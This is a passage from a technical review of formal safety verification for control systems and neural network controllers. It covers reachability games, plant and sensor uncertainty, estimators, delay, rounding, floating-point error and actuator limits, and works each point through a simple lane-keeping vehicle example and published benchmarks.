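The method assigns each state x at step k a value V(x, k), the smallest safety margin the controller can guarantee from there to the end of the horizon. For the vehicle:

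V(x, k) = min{ 0.3 − |x|, max over u of min over w of V(a·x + u + w, k + 1) }

At the last step the value is 0.3 − |x|, and the calculation works backwards from there. The opponent can force a failure from any state with a negative value, and these states make up the backward reachable tube.

The order of max and min matters because it makes the controller act first, without information about the push. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) describes this as the standard assumption in robust control. A controller given each push in advance could cancel it.

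The same calculation works for a fixed controller if we leave out the maximum over u. With one step to go, the faulty vehicle with a = 1.2 and u = −0.5x is guaranteed to stay safe only if |x| is at most 0.286. With two to six steps to go, the limit falls to 0.265, 0.236, 0.195, 0.135 and 0.050. With seven to go, no starting point is guaranteed to be safe, which matches the failure at step 7 in the first section. A controller that is free to choose its command can cancel the offset with u = −1.2x, and then every start within 0.3 is safe forever. An engineer can therefore also use the game to tell whether the plant is impossible to control safely or just needs a better controller.

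Standard solvers store V on a grid, which limits them to plants with few state variables. At 100 points per state variable, a plant with two needs 10,000 points and a drone with twelve needs 10²⁴. In the 2026 paper, a neural network is trained to approximate V instead. This can handle more state variables, but it gives a proof only if the approximation error is also bounded.

### Unlimited horizons and symbolic parameters

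For an unlimited horizon, engineers can use a certificate instead of computing reachable sets. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verification tool, describes how to find one under bounded disturbances. The certificate is a function of the state whose change in one step has a known bound that depends on the disturbance. For the vehicle with a in [0.9, 1.1], |x| itself works. Its next value is at most 0.6·|x| + 0.1, so an offset within 0.25 stays within 0.25.

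The proof can also leave the numbers as symbols. Suppose a differs from 1 by at most e, pushes are at most W and the safety limit is L. From any |x| ≤ L, the next offset is at most (0.5 + e)·L + W, so the vehicle stays within the limit forever if

W ≤ (0.5 − e)·L.

An engineer who later measures e more accurately only has to put the new value into the formula. Because the argument covers one step at a time, it also holds if a varies during the run.

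Prebet and colleagues prove their highway rule in this way, letting the braking force and reaction time vary within bounds. They explain the technique with a simpler car, whose controller sets its velocity v directly and acts at least once every T seconds. The car's position p starts positive and must stay positive. If the controller only picks velocities for which p + T·v > 0, the car cannot reach zero before the controller acts again. The proof holds for every positive T and any number of control cycles.

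### Uncertain plants in the ARCH-COMP rounds

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Its category for neural network controllers gives a good picture of what current tools can prove, but its benchmarks contain very little uncertainty about the plant. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers a round with five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the next round, which had the same tools except NNV. Both rounds used the same 12 benchmarks.

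Almost all of the uncertainty in the benchmarks is in the starting state, and none of them gives a range for a physical parameter. The quadrotor's mass is exactly 1.4, the pendulums have no friction, and in the cruise control benchmark the car ahead always brakes with the same command.

Only one benchmark, Unicycle, includes a bounded disturbance. A simple car has to reach a target region within 10 seconds, while an error of up to 0.0001 affects its acceleration. The results were:

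| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified in 8.1 s | verified in 8.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified in 10.1 s | verified in 10.5 s |
| JuliaReach | verified in 16.3 s | verified in 7.1 s |
| NNV | unknown | did not take part |
| immrax | no result given | no result given |

The disturbance is tiny. If the controller did not react to it, the disturbance could shift the car by at most 0.005 units in 10 seconds, while the starting positions span 0.05 units in each direction. JuliaReach also treats the disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover one that changes during the run.

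In another benchmark, VerticalCAS, the uncertainty is in how a pilot responds. A set of networks advises the pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and for most advisories the pilot can choose any of three accelerations. The specification requires safety for every choice, but the organisers let tools that cannot handle this consider only the middle acceleration at each step, or only the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closest together. In 2026, CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified two of the four initial climb rates with the middle choice and found violations for the other two. With the worst choice, they verified only one.

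Even that one result falls short of the specification, because picking the most harmful acceleration at each step is short-sighted. A milder choice now might lead to worse advice later, which a Hamilton–Jacobi opponent would take into account.

The competition therefore provides good evidence of how well tools handle networks and nonlinear plants, but almost none of how much plant uncertainty they can tolerate. Sasaki and colleagues call for harder benchmarks with larger networks, richer plant dynamics or more challenging specifications.

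### How large can the sets be?

A larger set is more likely to contain the real plant, but it makes a proof less likely to succeed. For the vehicle, the formula above gives the exact tradeoff. If a is known to be 1, the proof holds for pushes of up to 0.15. If a could be off by 0.1, it holds for pushes of up to 0.12, and if a could be off by 0.2, only up to 0.09. The faulty vehicle has a = 1.2, which is the last case, so an engineer who had allowed for it would have found that the proof fails with pushes of 0.1.

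When a proof fails like this, the engineer can measure the parameter a more precisely, accept a shorter horizon or change the controller. With the controller u = −x, the closed loop multiplies the offset by at most 0.2 for any a between 0.8 and 1.2, and the bound falls to 0.125. Shrinking the uncertainty set just to make the proof succeed would be a mistake, because the proof would then no longer cover the plant.

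Verification sometimes fails because of the tool rather than the controller. In both ARCH-COMP rounds, JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor over the full starting range, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. It succeeded only when the range in each uncertain direction was a hundred times smaller. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the full range, but CROWN-Reach did so by splitting it into 1,024 parts and computing for almost an hour.

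In other cases, the disturbances are too large for any controller, and no tool can help. For linear plants with limited commands, Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for the disturbance sizes beyond which every controller fails. For unstable plants, whose deviations grow if left alone, the critical size depends mainly on how fast the deviations grow. Suppose the vehicle has a = 1.2 and its commands cannot exceed 0.1. Repeated pushes of 0.09 in the same direction take it to 0.09, then to at least 0.098, then to at least 0.108, and eventually past any limit. The largest push a controller can withstand indefinitely in this case is about 0.083.

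An engineer can also start with a large set of possible parameter values and shrink it during operation. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (Dorsey, Garg and Goel, 2026) estimates unknown parameters while the plant runs and computes a bound on the estimation error. This bound never increases, and the controller keeps a safety margin that depends on it. In two simulated examples, the controller stayed in the safe set, or recovered to it from outside, and reached its goal. A controller that used a fixed, wrong parameter value did neither. The method still needs an initial bound on the parameter error, which has to come from measurements or knowledge of the plant.

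## What if the controller sees noisy sensors instead of the true state?

When the controller sees noisy sensors, the proof has to cover the measurement errors as well as the plant. Most of the methods in the previous section give the controller the exact state. Real controllers work from sensor readings, which control engineers call output feedback. These readings contain errors and often leave out part of the state. For example, a single camera image can show where a car is but not how fast it is moving.

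### A noisy sensor on the example vehicle

Take the vehicle with a = 1 and pushes w of up to 0.1. Suppose its sensor reports x + v, where the measurement error v is at most 0.05 in either direction. The controller now computes u = −0.5·(x + v), so the closed loop is:

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) − 0.5·v(k) + w(k)

The bound on |x| rises from 0.2 to (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05)/0.5 = 0.25. Measurement errors of up to 0.1 raise it to 0.3, which is exactly the safety limit. The proof still succeeds, but it has no margin left for a wrong value of a or a stronger gust.

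Measurement errors can also make one controller worse than another that has the same bound with a perfect sensor. With a perfect sensor, u = −0.5x and u = −1.5x both have a bound of 0.2. But u = −1.5x multiplies every measurement error by 1.5 instead of 0.5, so errors of up to 0.05 raise its bound to 0.35, and the vehicle can exceed the limit.

### Plant and estimator as one system

When the sensors miss part of the state, engineers add a state estimator. It runs a copy of the plant model alongside the plant and corrects the copy whenever the predicted measurement differs from the real one. Write f for the plant model, h for the sensor, v for its error, π for the controller, c for the correction and x̂ for the estimate. With the estimation error e = x̂ − x, and leaving out disturbances, the closed loop is:

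x(k+1) = f(x, u)

e(k+1) = f(x + e, u) − f(x, u) + c(x + e, y − h(x + e))

where y = h(x) + v and u = π(x + e, y).

A proof has to bound x and e together, in a space with twice as many dimensions as the plant's own.

For a linear plant f(x, u) = Ax + Bu, the difference f(x + e, u) − f(x, u) is Ae, so with a linear correction the estimation error does not depend on the state or the command. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets* (2026) uses this independence to find a set that the error can never leave, then treats the error as one more bounded disturbance on the plant.

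This doesn't work in general for nonlinear plants. Suppose the vehicle's equation has an extra term, x(k+1) = x + x² + u, and the estimator corrects itself by half the difference between the measured and estimated offsets. With an exact sensor, the error follows:

e(k+1) = (0.5 + 2x(k) + e(k))·e(k)

Near x = 0, a small estimation error roughly halves at each step, but above x = 0.25 it grows. The estimator is therefore accurate only while the controller keeps x small, which the controller can do only while the estimate is accurate. A separate proof for either one would have to assume the conclusion of the other.

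*From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review, describes a similar problem with controllers designed to reach a target within a fixed time. Estimation errors early in a run can invalidate a certificate proved for the true state.

### Doyle's result on optimal controllers

Even for a linear plant, the shortcut works only if the estimator has the right model. If the vehicle has a = 1.2 but the estimator uses a = 1, the mismatch adds −0.2x to the error at every step, so the error depends on the state again.

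An LQG regulator combines the best linear controller for a quadratic cost with the best state estimator for Gaussian noise. Given the exact state, the controller alone has a guaranteed stability margin, so the loop stays stable even if the plant responds to commands half or twice as strongly as the model predicts. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed once the estimator is included.

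The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one command and one measurement. Suppose the real plant responds to commands m times as strongly as the estimator's model. Let q be the weight that the design puts on deviations of the state, and σ the intensity of the disturbances it assumes. With α = 2 + √(4 + q) and β = 2 + √(4 + σ), the loop can be stable only if

1 − (α + β − 4)/(2αβ) < m < 1 + 1/(αβ).

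With q = σ = 60, α and β are both 10, and the loop is stable only if m lies between 0.92 and 1.01. A motor just over 1 per cent stronger than the model would therefore make it unstable. Increasing q and σ brings both limits arbitrarily close to 1.

An LQG regulator can be robust, but being optimal for the plant model doesn't guarantee it, so engineers have to check each design. A safety proof for a controller with an estimator therefore needs to account for errors in the plant model as well as sensor noise.

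### Neural controllers with neural estimators

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues trained a neural controller, a neural estimator and a Lyapunov certificate together, then verified them on the combined system of plant state x and estimation error e. They describe this as the first formal stability guarantee for neural output feedback on general nonlinear plants.

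The certificate is a Lyapunov function V(x, e) of the plant state x and the estimation error e. It is zero when the plant is at its goal and the estimate is correct, and positive everywhere else. The verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, must show that at every point (x, e) in a box where V is below a threshold ρ, V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction in one step and the next point is still in the box. If this succeeds, the plant converges to the goal and the estimation error converges to zero from every start in the box with V below ρ. These starts make up the certified region.

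By design, the estimator's formula ensures that a correct estimate stays correct. The controller receives the raw measurement as well as the estimate, because different true states can have the same estimate.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated plants:

- An inverted pendulum had to balance upright with only its angle measured. Its motor could produce at most a third of the largest torque that gravity exerts.
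- A quadrotor moving in a vertical plane had to hold its height using six LiDAR rays with a range of 5 metres. The combined system has eight dimensions.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, improved the training. Yang and colleagues had trained on individual points where the certificate failed. Shi and colleagues instead trained on the bounds that a verifier computes for whole subregions, splitting the difficult subregions as training went on. They then passed these subregions to the verifier as a starting point. The table gives the volume of the certified region in (x, e) and the verification time:

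| Plant | Region, Yang and colleagues | Region, Shi and colleagues | Time, Yang and colleagues | Time, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle only | 6.26 | 12.23 | 94 s | 5.3 s |
| Quadrotor, six rays | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

The new quadrotor region has 164 times the volume, but in eight dimensions that is only about 1.9 times the width in each direction. It fills about 0.1 per cent of the box that the verifier searched, compared with about half for the pendulum. The quadrotor proof was unfinished after 12 hours without the subregions from training. The same method took 49 seconds for a quadrotor whose controller receives the exact state.

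### Do these proofs include sensor noise?

Both papers assume that the measurement is exactly h(x) and that only the starting state and the starting estimate are uncertain. Their proofs therefore cover partial observation but not noise. With persistent noise, the claim would have to change, because the loop could no longer settle exactly at its goal. In the scalar example, measurement errors of up to 0.05 can keep the vehicle up to 0.05 from the middle of the lane even without wind.

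*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives a certificate for bounded disturbances that can also cover noisy sensors. The paper states it for controllers that receive the exact state, but the mathematics also works with (x, e) as the state and the measurement error as part of the disturbance. The verifier would then have to search over the measurement errors too, which adds dimensions to a problem that already takes a lot of computation with eight dimensions.

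Several papers from 2026 address parts of the problem:

- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, certify a neural estimator that also estimates the disturbance. They assume noise-free measurements and a known limit on how fast the disturbance can change. Their "disturbance" includes the plant's own nonlinear dynamics, so this limit depends partly on how the controlled plant moves, which a closed-loop proof would have to establish.
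- *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) tests a learned controller with noisy measurements in simulation. The controller still worked, but it settled further from its target. The paper leaves formal guarantees under noise to future work.
- *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives safety guarantees that allow for estimation error and limited commands. The controller keeps the estimate inside a set chosen so that the true state must also be safe.

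Methods still commonly assume exact state measurements. For example, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains a controller and certificate together for plants with known dynamics and a fully measured state.

### A learned model of LiDAR noise

For cameras and LiDAR, a single bound on the measurement error is often useless, because a bound wide enough to cover reflected LiDAR rays would make almost any proof fail. But reflections depend on the car's position and heading, so a model of the noise can depend on the state too.

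In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) modeled LiDAR noise for the F1/10 racing car, using scans from hardware trials where reflections had led to crashes. They kept the geometric LiDAR model and added a neural network that predicts which of the 21 rays will be reflected at each position and heading. The combined model sets those rays to the scanner's maximum range. The recordings didn't include the car's true position, so the team estimated it from the scans. They also trained a denoiser, a small network that removes noise from each scan before it reaches the controller.

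They then used Verisig to prove that one of the original controllers, with the denoiser, takes the first turn safely under the learned noise. They did the same for mountain car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. There the controller received the car's exact speed but had to work out its position from an image with altered contrast or blur. Every case was verified:

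| Task | Slices | Average time per slice | Average branches | Total processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, contrast | 816 | 13.4 h | 1.26 | about 11,000 h |
| Mountain car, blur | 2,057 | 17.4 h | 1.02 | about 35,700 h |
| Mountain car, both | 1,272 | 17.1 h | 1.38 | about 21,700 h |
| F1/10 car | 8,236 | 3.0 h | 6.88 | about 24,600 h |

Branches are cases the tool has to follow separately, for example because a ray might or might not be reflected. The racing car needed starting slices about 25 micrometres wide, 200 times thinner than the half-centimetre slices in the original study, and the total processor time was more than 200 times as long.

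The proof covers only the single pattern of reflections that the noise network predicts for each position and heading, which is less than the phrase "under LiDAR noise" suggests. The version of the network used in the proof got at least one ray wrong in 13 per cent of the scans it was trained on. With only 115 recorded runs, the team kept none back for testing.

They also compared crashes in simulation with crashes on the car, without the denoiser. Averaged over the twelve original controllers, 72 per cent of simulated runs were safe, against 63 per cent on hardware. The simulated rate was higher for ten of the twelve controllers, and for one it was 88 per cent, against 40 per cent on the car. Each hardware figure comes from only about ten runs, so chance explains some of the difference. Still, a noise model for a safety proof should overestimate the noise rather than underestimate it. Waite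 and colleagues left a hardware test of the verified system to future work.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

A proof needs only a bound on the sensor error at each position, not a prediction of the noise. Suppose the example vehicle's sensor is accurate to 0.05 while |x| is at most 0.25, but can be wrong by 0.5 closer to the edge of the lane. A proof that uses 0.5 everywhere gives a bound of 0.7 on |x| and fails. A proof that uses both error bounds shows that a vehicle that starts within 0.25 stays within 0.25, so it never reaches the positions where the error can be 0.5.

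*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) estimates such bounds from simulated runs. An optimiser divides the state space into regions, and conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses recorded errors to set an error bound for each region. The bounds are chosen so that, with at least 95 per cent probability, the error stays within them throughout a run. Verisig then computes reachable sets, treating these bounds as the worst case. The method extends an earlier version that *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested on mountain car.

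The alternative in the comparison sets a different error limit for each time step. On mountain car with blurred images, the best region-based limits reduced the total width of the reachable sets from 5.51 to 4.36, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48. The gain was small on the F1/10 car, where the guaranteed minimum distance from the walls rose from 20 to 21 centimetres. In 2,000 new simulated runs of the car, the errors stayed within the region-based limits about 97 per cent of the time.

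The 95 per cent applies only to the controller, starting states and sensor errors represented in the data, so a hallway with shinier walls would need new recordings. *VISION-SLS* (2026) similarly guarantees safety on the condition that its learned error bound, which depends on the state, is valid. It uses this bound to plan a path and a controller together. In an F1/10 driving task, all of its runs were safe, compared with 93 per cent for an earlier method.

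Other researchers put a model of the sensor or estimator into the proof:

- Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, describe uncertainty in camera images as geometric changes. Moving a camera shifts the whole picture together, whereas the more usual bound on pixel noise lets every pixel change independently.
- *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model that can produce many images for the same state. The verifier bounds all of them, so the proof isn't limited to one predicted image.
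- *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) extends the game between controller and disturbance. The opponent also chooses the error in the state estimate, within a given set.

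## How do sampling, delay, rounding and actuator limits break a proof?

Sampling, delay, rounding and actuator limits break a proof that assumes the controller reads the state at exact intervals, computes each command instantly and exactly, and has motors that always deliver the full command. Engineers can usually add these effects to the plant model, as an extra disturbance or an extra state, and check whether the proof still holds. The example vehicle with a = 1 shows how much each effect reduces the safety margin. With the controller u = −0.5x and pushes of up to 0.1, its offset never exceeds 0.2, which is within the safety limit of 0.3.

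### Between samples

A digital controller reads its sensors at intervals and holds each command until the next reading. A discrete-time proof compares the reachable set with the unsafe states only at those moments. A car driving at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres between checks made 0.1 seconds apart, so the proof could hold even if the car hits a pole between them.

Suppose the example vehicle is at 0.2, and a gust pushes it 0.2 further out in the first half of a step and 0.2 back in the second half. The two pushes cancel, so w = 0 in the model. But halfway through the step the vehicle is at 0.2 − 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.35, which is over the limit. To rule this out, a proof has to bound the wind at every instant and compute reachable sets for whole time intervals.

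Control periods can also vary in length. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) considers a car that must reach a goal without passing it, and lets an opponent choose the length of each period, between T/2 and T. The proof covers every moment within each period. Safety needs only the upper limit, while the lower limit matters for reaching the goal because an opponent who could make the periods arbitrarily short could keep time from advancing.

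The example vehicle tolerates irregular sampling well. If a command stays in force for τ steps, the offset changes from x to (1 − 0.5τ)·x, plus pushes of up to 0.1τ. The bound is still 0.2 for any τ up to 2, so the controller could skip every second reading without raising that bound. With longer gaps, the controller overcorrects. The offset stays within 0.3 for gaps of up to 2.4 steps, but at 4 steps it has no bound.

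### Delay

A delay does more damage than a skipped reading, because the controller acts on old information. With a delay of one step, the closed loop is:

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5·x(k−1) + w(k)

A single push of size 1 now moves the vehicle to 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0 and so on. In the worst case, every push has the sign that does the most harm, so the bound is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values of these positions. The first four add up to 2.5, and each later group of four adds up to a quarter of the previous group's sum, so the total is 3.33. The bound therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.333.

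The vehicle can break the limit at step 7 if the wind pushes it to one side for three steps, drops for one step, then pushes it to the other side for three steps. A steady crosswind only takes it to 0.25, so a test in steady wind would miss the violation. With a three-step delay, the loop is unstable even without wind.

To include a known delay in a proof, an engineer adds the previous offset to the state, plus one older offset for each additional step of delay. If the delay varies, the engineer can treat it as chosen by an opponent at every step, up to a maximum.

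The controller can also compensate for the delay by using the command it has already sent to predict where the vehicle will be when the next command takes effect. The prediction leaves out only the push that arrives in the meantime. Using the predicted offset in u = −0.5x lowers the bound to 0.3, and cancelling the whole predicted offset lowers it to 0.2. No controller can do better with this delay, because two pushes always arrive before it can respond to the first. The prediction depends on the plant model, so an error in a affects it too.

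Paluch, Bolli and colleagues (2024) used this kind of compensation on hardware in *FPGA Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car*. They trained a neural network to imitate a slower controller that plans a sequence of future commands. They estimated that perception and actuation on their small racing car together took 80 milliseconds, or four control steps, so they had the network learn the command planned for four steps ahead. They found this essential to getting a working network. At 2.4 metres per second, its speed in the hallway trial, the car travels 19 centimetres in 80 milliseconds.

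In their review of autonomous racing, *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026) distinguish two sources of delay. Estimation delay makes the car plan from an outdated position. Execution latency arises because perception, planning and control share one computer. This latency varies from cycle to cycle, but simulators often assume fixed computing times. Maghsoumi and Fallah argue that stability often depends on the worst latency rather than the average, since one scheduling spike or dropped frame can destabilise a car near its limits. They also warn of "performance flip", where the controller that ranks best in simulation does worse than its rivals on the real car.

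The review compares six earlier racing studies and has no measurements of its own. All six studies used real cars, but the review credits only three with fully addressing real-time execution. Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend that researchers publish latency histograms or high percentiles, which would help with comparisons. A worst-case proof needs a firm upper bound on latency, because at 50 commands per second, a latency above the 99th percentile occurs about once every two seconds.

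### Rounding

Suppose the vehicle's steering accepts commands only in steps of 0.1. Rounding then changes each command by up to 0.05. Adding this error to the disturbance in the proof makes the bound 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, which uses up the whole margin.

This is somewhat pessimistic, because rounding errors aren't arbitrary. A vehicle that starts at 0 never exceeds 0.2. But rounding weakens the controller. Within 0.1 of the middle of the lane, every command rounds to zero. If the vehicle starts at 0.29, a steady push of 0.1 holds it there, whereas exact commands would bring it back towards 0.2.

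Sensors round their readings too, and sampling faster can increase the resulting error in estimated speed. Paluch and colleagues also balanced a pole on a moving cart, whose position sensor has a resolution of about 0.08 millimetres. A difference of one sensor count changes the estimated speed by 8.4 centimetres per second at 1,000 readings per second, but by only 0.4 centimetres per second at 50. They averaged the speed estimates to reduce this error, which added 5 milliseconds of delay.

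### A safety game against small errors

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, include errors of this kind in safety proofs with an unlimited horizon. They start, as in the highway proof, from a rule that says which commands are safe in each state, proved in exact arithmetic. Their method then has three steps:

1. Check that the rule tolerates errors, by treating control as a game. The "good Demon" picks a command that the rule permits. The "bad Angel" can alter the sensor reading beforehand and the command afterwards, within fixed bounds. In every state that the safety proof covers, Demon needs a command that the rule still permits after Angel's changes.
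2. Verify that the network's own commands always win this game.
3. Choose number formats for the network so that its rounding errors stay within Angel's bounds. A program called Daisy does this for fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a set number of binary digits after the point.

Their introductory example is a robot at distance p from a wall, which chooses a speed v towards the wall at least once every T seconds. The rule "v ≥ 0 and T·v ≤ p" is safe in exact arithmetic. But at the wall it permits only v = 0, and any positive error then causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because small errors can still carry the robot forward in every cycle, so the robot has to be able to reverse.

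For T = 1, Teuber and colleagues test the controller v = M − 100/(p + 10). With M = 10, the robot stops exactly at the wall, so it has no tolerance for error. With M = 9.5, it backs away from the wall at a speed of 0.5. If the robot is touching the wall, its sensor reads 0.25 and the actuator adds 0.25 to the command, then the controller commands −0.256 and the robot moves at −0.006. This is just safe, because the robot is still backing away. They prove that errors of this size are safe at every distance up to 100. Rounding requires a tolerance far smaller than 0.25, so Daisy could reduce the numbers from 32 bits to at most 17, which cut the computing time from 68 clock cycles to 30.

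They then applied the method to two cruise control networks and two of the VerticalCAS networks that advise pilots:

| Network | Verification, exact arithmetic | Verification with errors | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 |
| Cruise control, three possible actions | 59 s | 1 min | 32 |
| VerticalCAS, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 |
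| VerticalCAS, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 |

The existing rule for continuous cruise control failed the first step because it let the car get so close to the car ahead that only exact maximum braking would avoid a crash, which real brakes can't deliver. After the rule was revised, the network passed with errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. For networks that choose between separate actions, even a tiny error can switch the choice, for example from braking to accelerating, so the proof has to show that this happens only where both actions are safe.

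Using different formats for different numbers saved only 2 to 6 per cent of the bits in these case studies. If Daisy is allowed to use the whole error bound for rounding, as it was for the continuous cruise control network, the proof leaves no margin for actuator error. To cover both, an engineer would have to divide the bound between rounding and actuator error.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Most computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, but network verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists CORA, NNV and alpha-beta-CROWN among the tools that make this assumption.

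Murray tested how much this matters, using image classifiers and not closed loops. The guarantee in question is that every image within a given distance of a certain image gets the same label. It came from a verifier that is itself formally verified and calculates exactly. Murray nevertheless found pairs of inputs that violate the guarantee when the network runs in floating point:

| Number format | Distances at which guarantees failed |
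|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

These distances are much smaller than 0.3, the usual distance for the handwritten-digit network. At 0.3, Murray's search found no false guarantees for test images on the ordinary 32-bit network.

The result was different for a network that Murray had deliberately altered. The network adds a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect at the output, which changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding removes much of the signal. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The verifier still issued guarantees for 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those guarantees were false. For a similarly altered network trained on colour photographs, at least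 370 guarantees, or 7.9 per cent, were false.

Murray repairs the guarantee by bounding how far rounding can move the outputs and requiring that much extra margin. The share of digit images that the 32-bit network classifies correctly with a guarantee then falls from 95.40 to 95.17 per cent. For the colour photographs, it falls from 35.95 to 16.96 per cent, or to 27.52 per cent with measurements from a more precise run. The method cannot guarantee anything with 16-bit numbers.

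The result of a calculation depends on the order of operations as well as the number format. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order of additions from run to run. Szász et al. prove that a verifier that correctly bounds the exact network may therefore fail to bound the deployed one.

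In a closed loop, an engineer can treat the rounding error as a disturbance. If it changes the command by at most η, the example vehicle's bound rises by 2η. For an ordinary 32-bit network, η is probably too small to break any proof that has some margin, but the engineer still has to calculate it. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) accounts for such errors during design by searching for controllers that meet the specification despite sampling and finite-precision arithmetic.

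### Actuator limits and lag

Every actuator has a largest command it can carry out, and it saturates when the controller's command exceeds that limit. The example controller never commands more than 0.1, because the offset never exceeds 0.2. The proof therefore still holds with an actuator limit of 0.1.

With an actuator limit of 0.08, a steady wind push of 0.1 moves the vehicle 0.02 further at every step once the actuator saturates. The vehicle reaches 0.175 at step 3 and 0.315 at step 10, and it drifts without bound. No controller could prevent this, because the actuator is weaker than the wind.

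A proof can deal with saturation by showing that the commands stay below the limit throughout the reachable set. The team behind the aeroplane funnels had assumed this without checking it, and one flight hit a pole. Alternatively, the limit can become part of the network. Two ReLU neurons cut any command u to the range from −m to m exactly:

ReLU(u + m) − ReLU(u − m) − m

Actuators also take time to respond. Suppose the steering moves only halfway from its current position to the commanded one at each step. The steering position then becomes an extra state, and the bound on the offset rises from 0.2 to about 0.28, which is still safe. Rounding commands to steps of 0.1 without this lag gives a bound of 0.3, which is also safe. With both lag and rounding, the same kind of calculation gives about 0.41, and the proof fails. Maghsoumi and Fallah describe this pattern in racing, where errors that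 seem acceptable one at a time can combine to make a car unstable.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Engineers often leave an actuator's lag out of the plant model because it dies out quickly. The classic warning against this comes from adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable for plants with unknown parameters. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the command appears. A neglected lag makes the plant's actual relative degree larger than the one the designer assumed.

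Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated such a controller on a plant with the model y′ = −y + 2u. They added fast dynamics that the model left out, which die out about 15 times faster than the plant itself. The controller feeds back the output with a gain g, which it adjusts as it runs. On the model, every positive g is stable. With the neglected dynamics, the behaviour of the loop depends on the polynomial

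s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458g,

and the loop becomes unstable when g exceeds about 17.

The controller changes its gain g at a rate proportional to the measured output times the tracking error. A disturbance in the measurement appears in both factors, so their product can have a non-zero average, which makes g drift. In one simulation, with a constant target of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5·sin(8t), the output seemed to have settled, but g kept drifting until the loop became unstable. A smaller disturbance only postpones the instability. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving the remaining disturbance quadruples the time.

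The error from the neglected dynamics depends on how strongly the controller acts, which keeps changing as the controller adapts, so adding a fixed disturbance set to the proof would not have solved the problem.

The 1983 report concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. In a journal version with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published and suggested safeguards such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. In an accompanying commentary, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström recommended pausing adaptation when the signals carry too little information, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

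Later proofs included the neglected dynamics. *Output Feedback Tracking Control for a Class of Uncertain Systems* (2011) places an unknown stable lag and a delay between the controller and the plant, and uses Rohrs' plant as an example. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) caps the adjustable gain and proves that all signals then stay bounded for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs' example. The cap has to be low enough for the loop to be stable with the neglected dynamics, which for Rohrs' plant means below about 17. The designer therefore still needs some knowledge of the fast dynamics, but not a full model.

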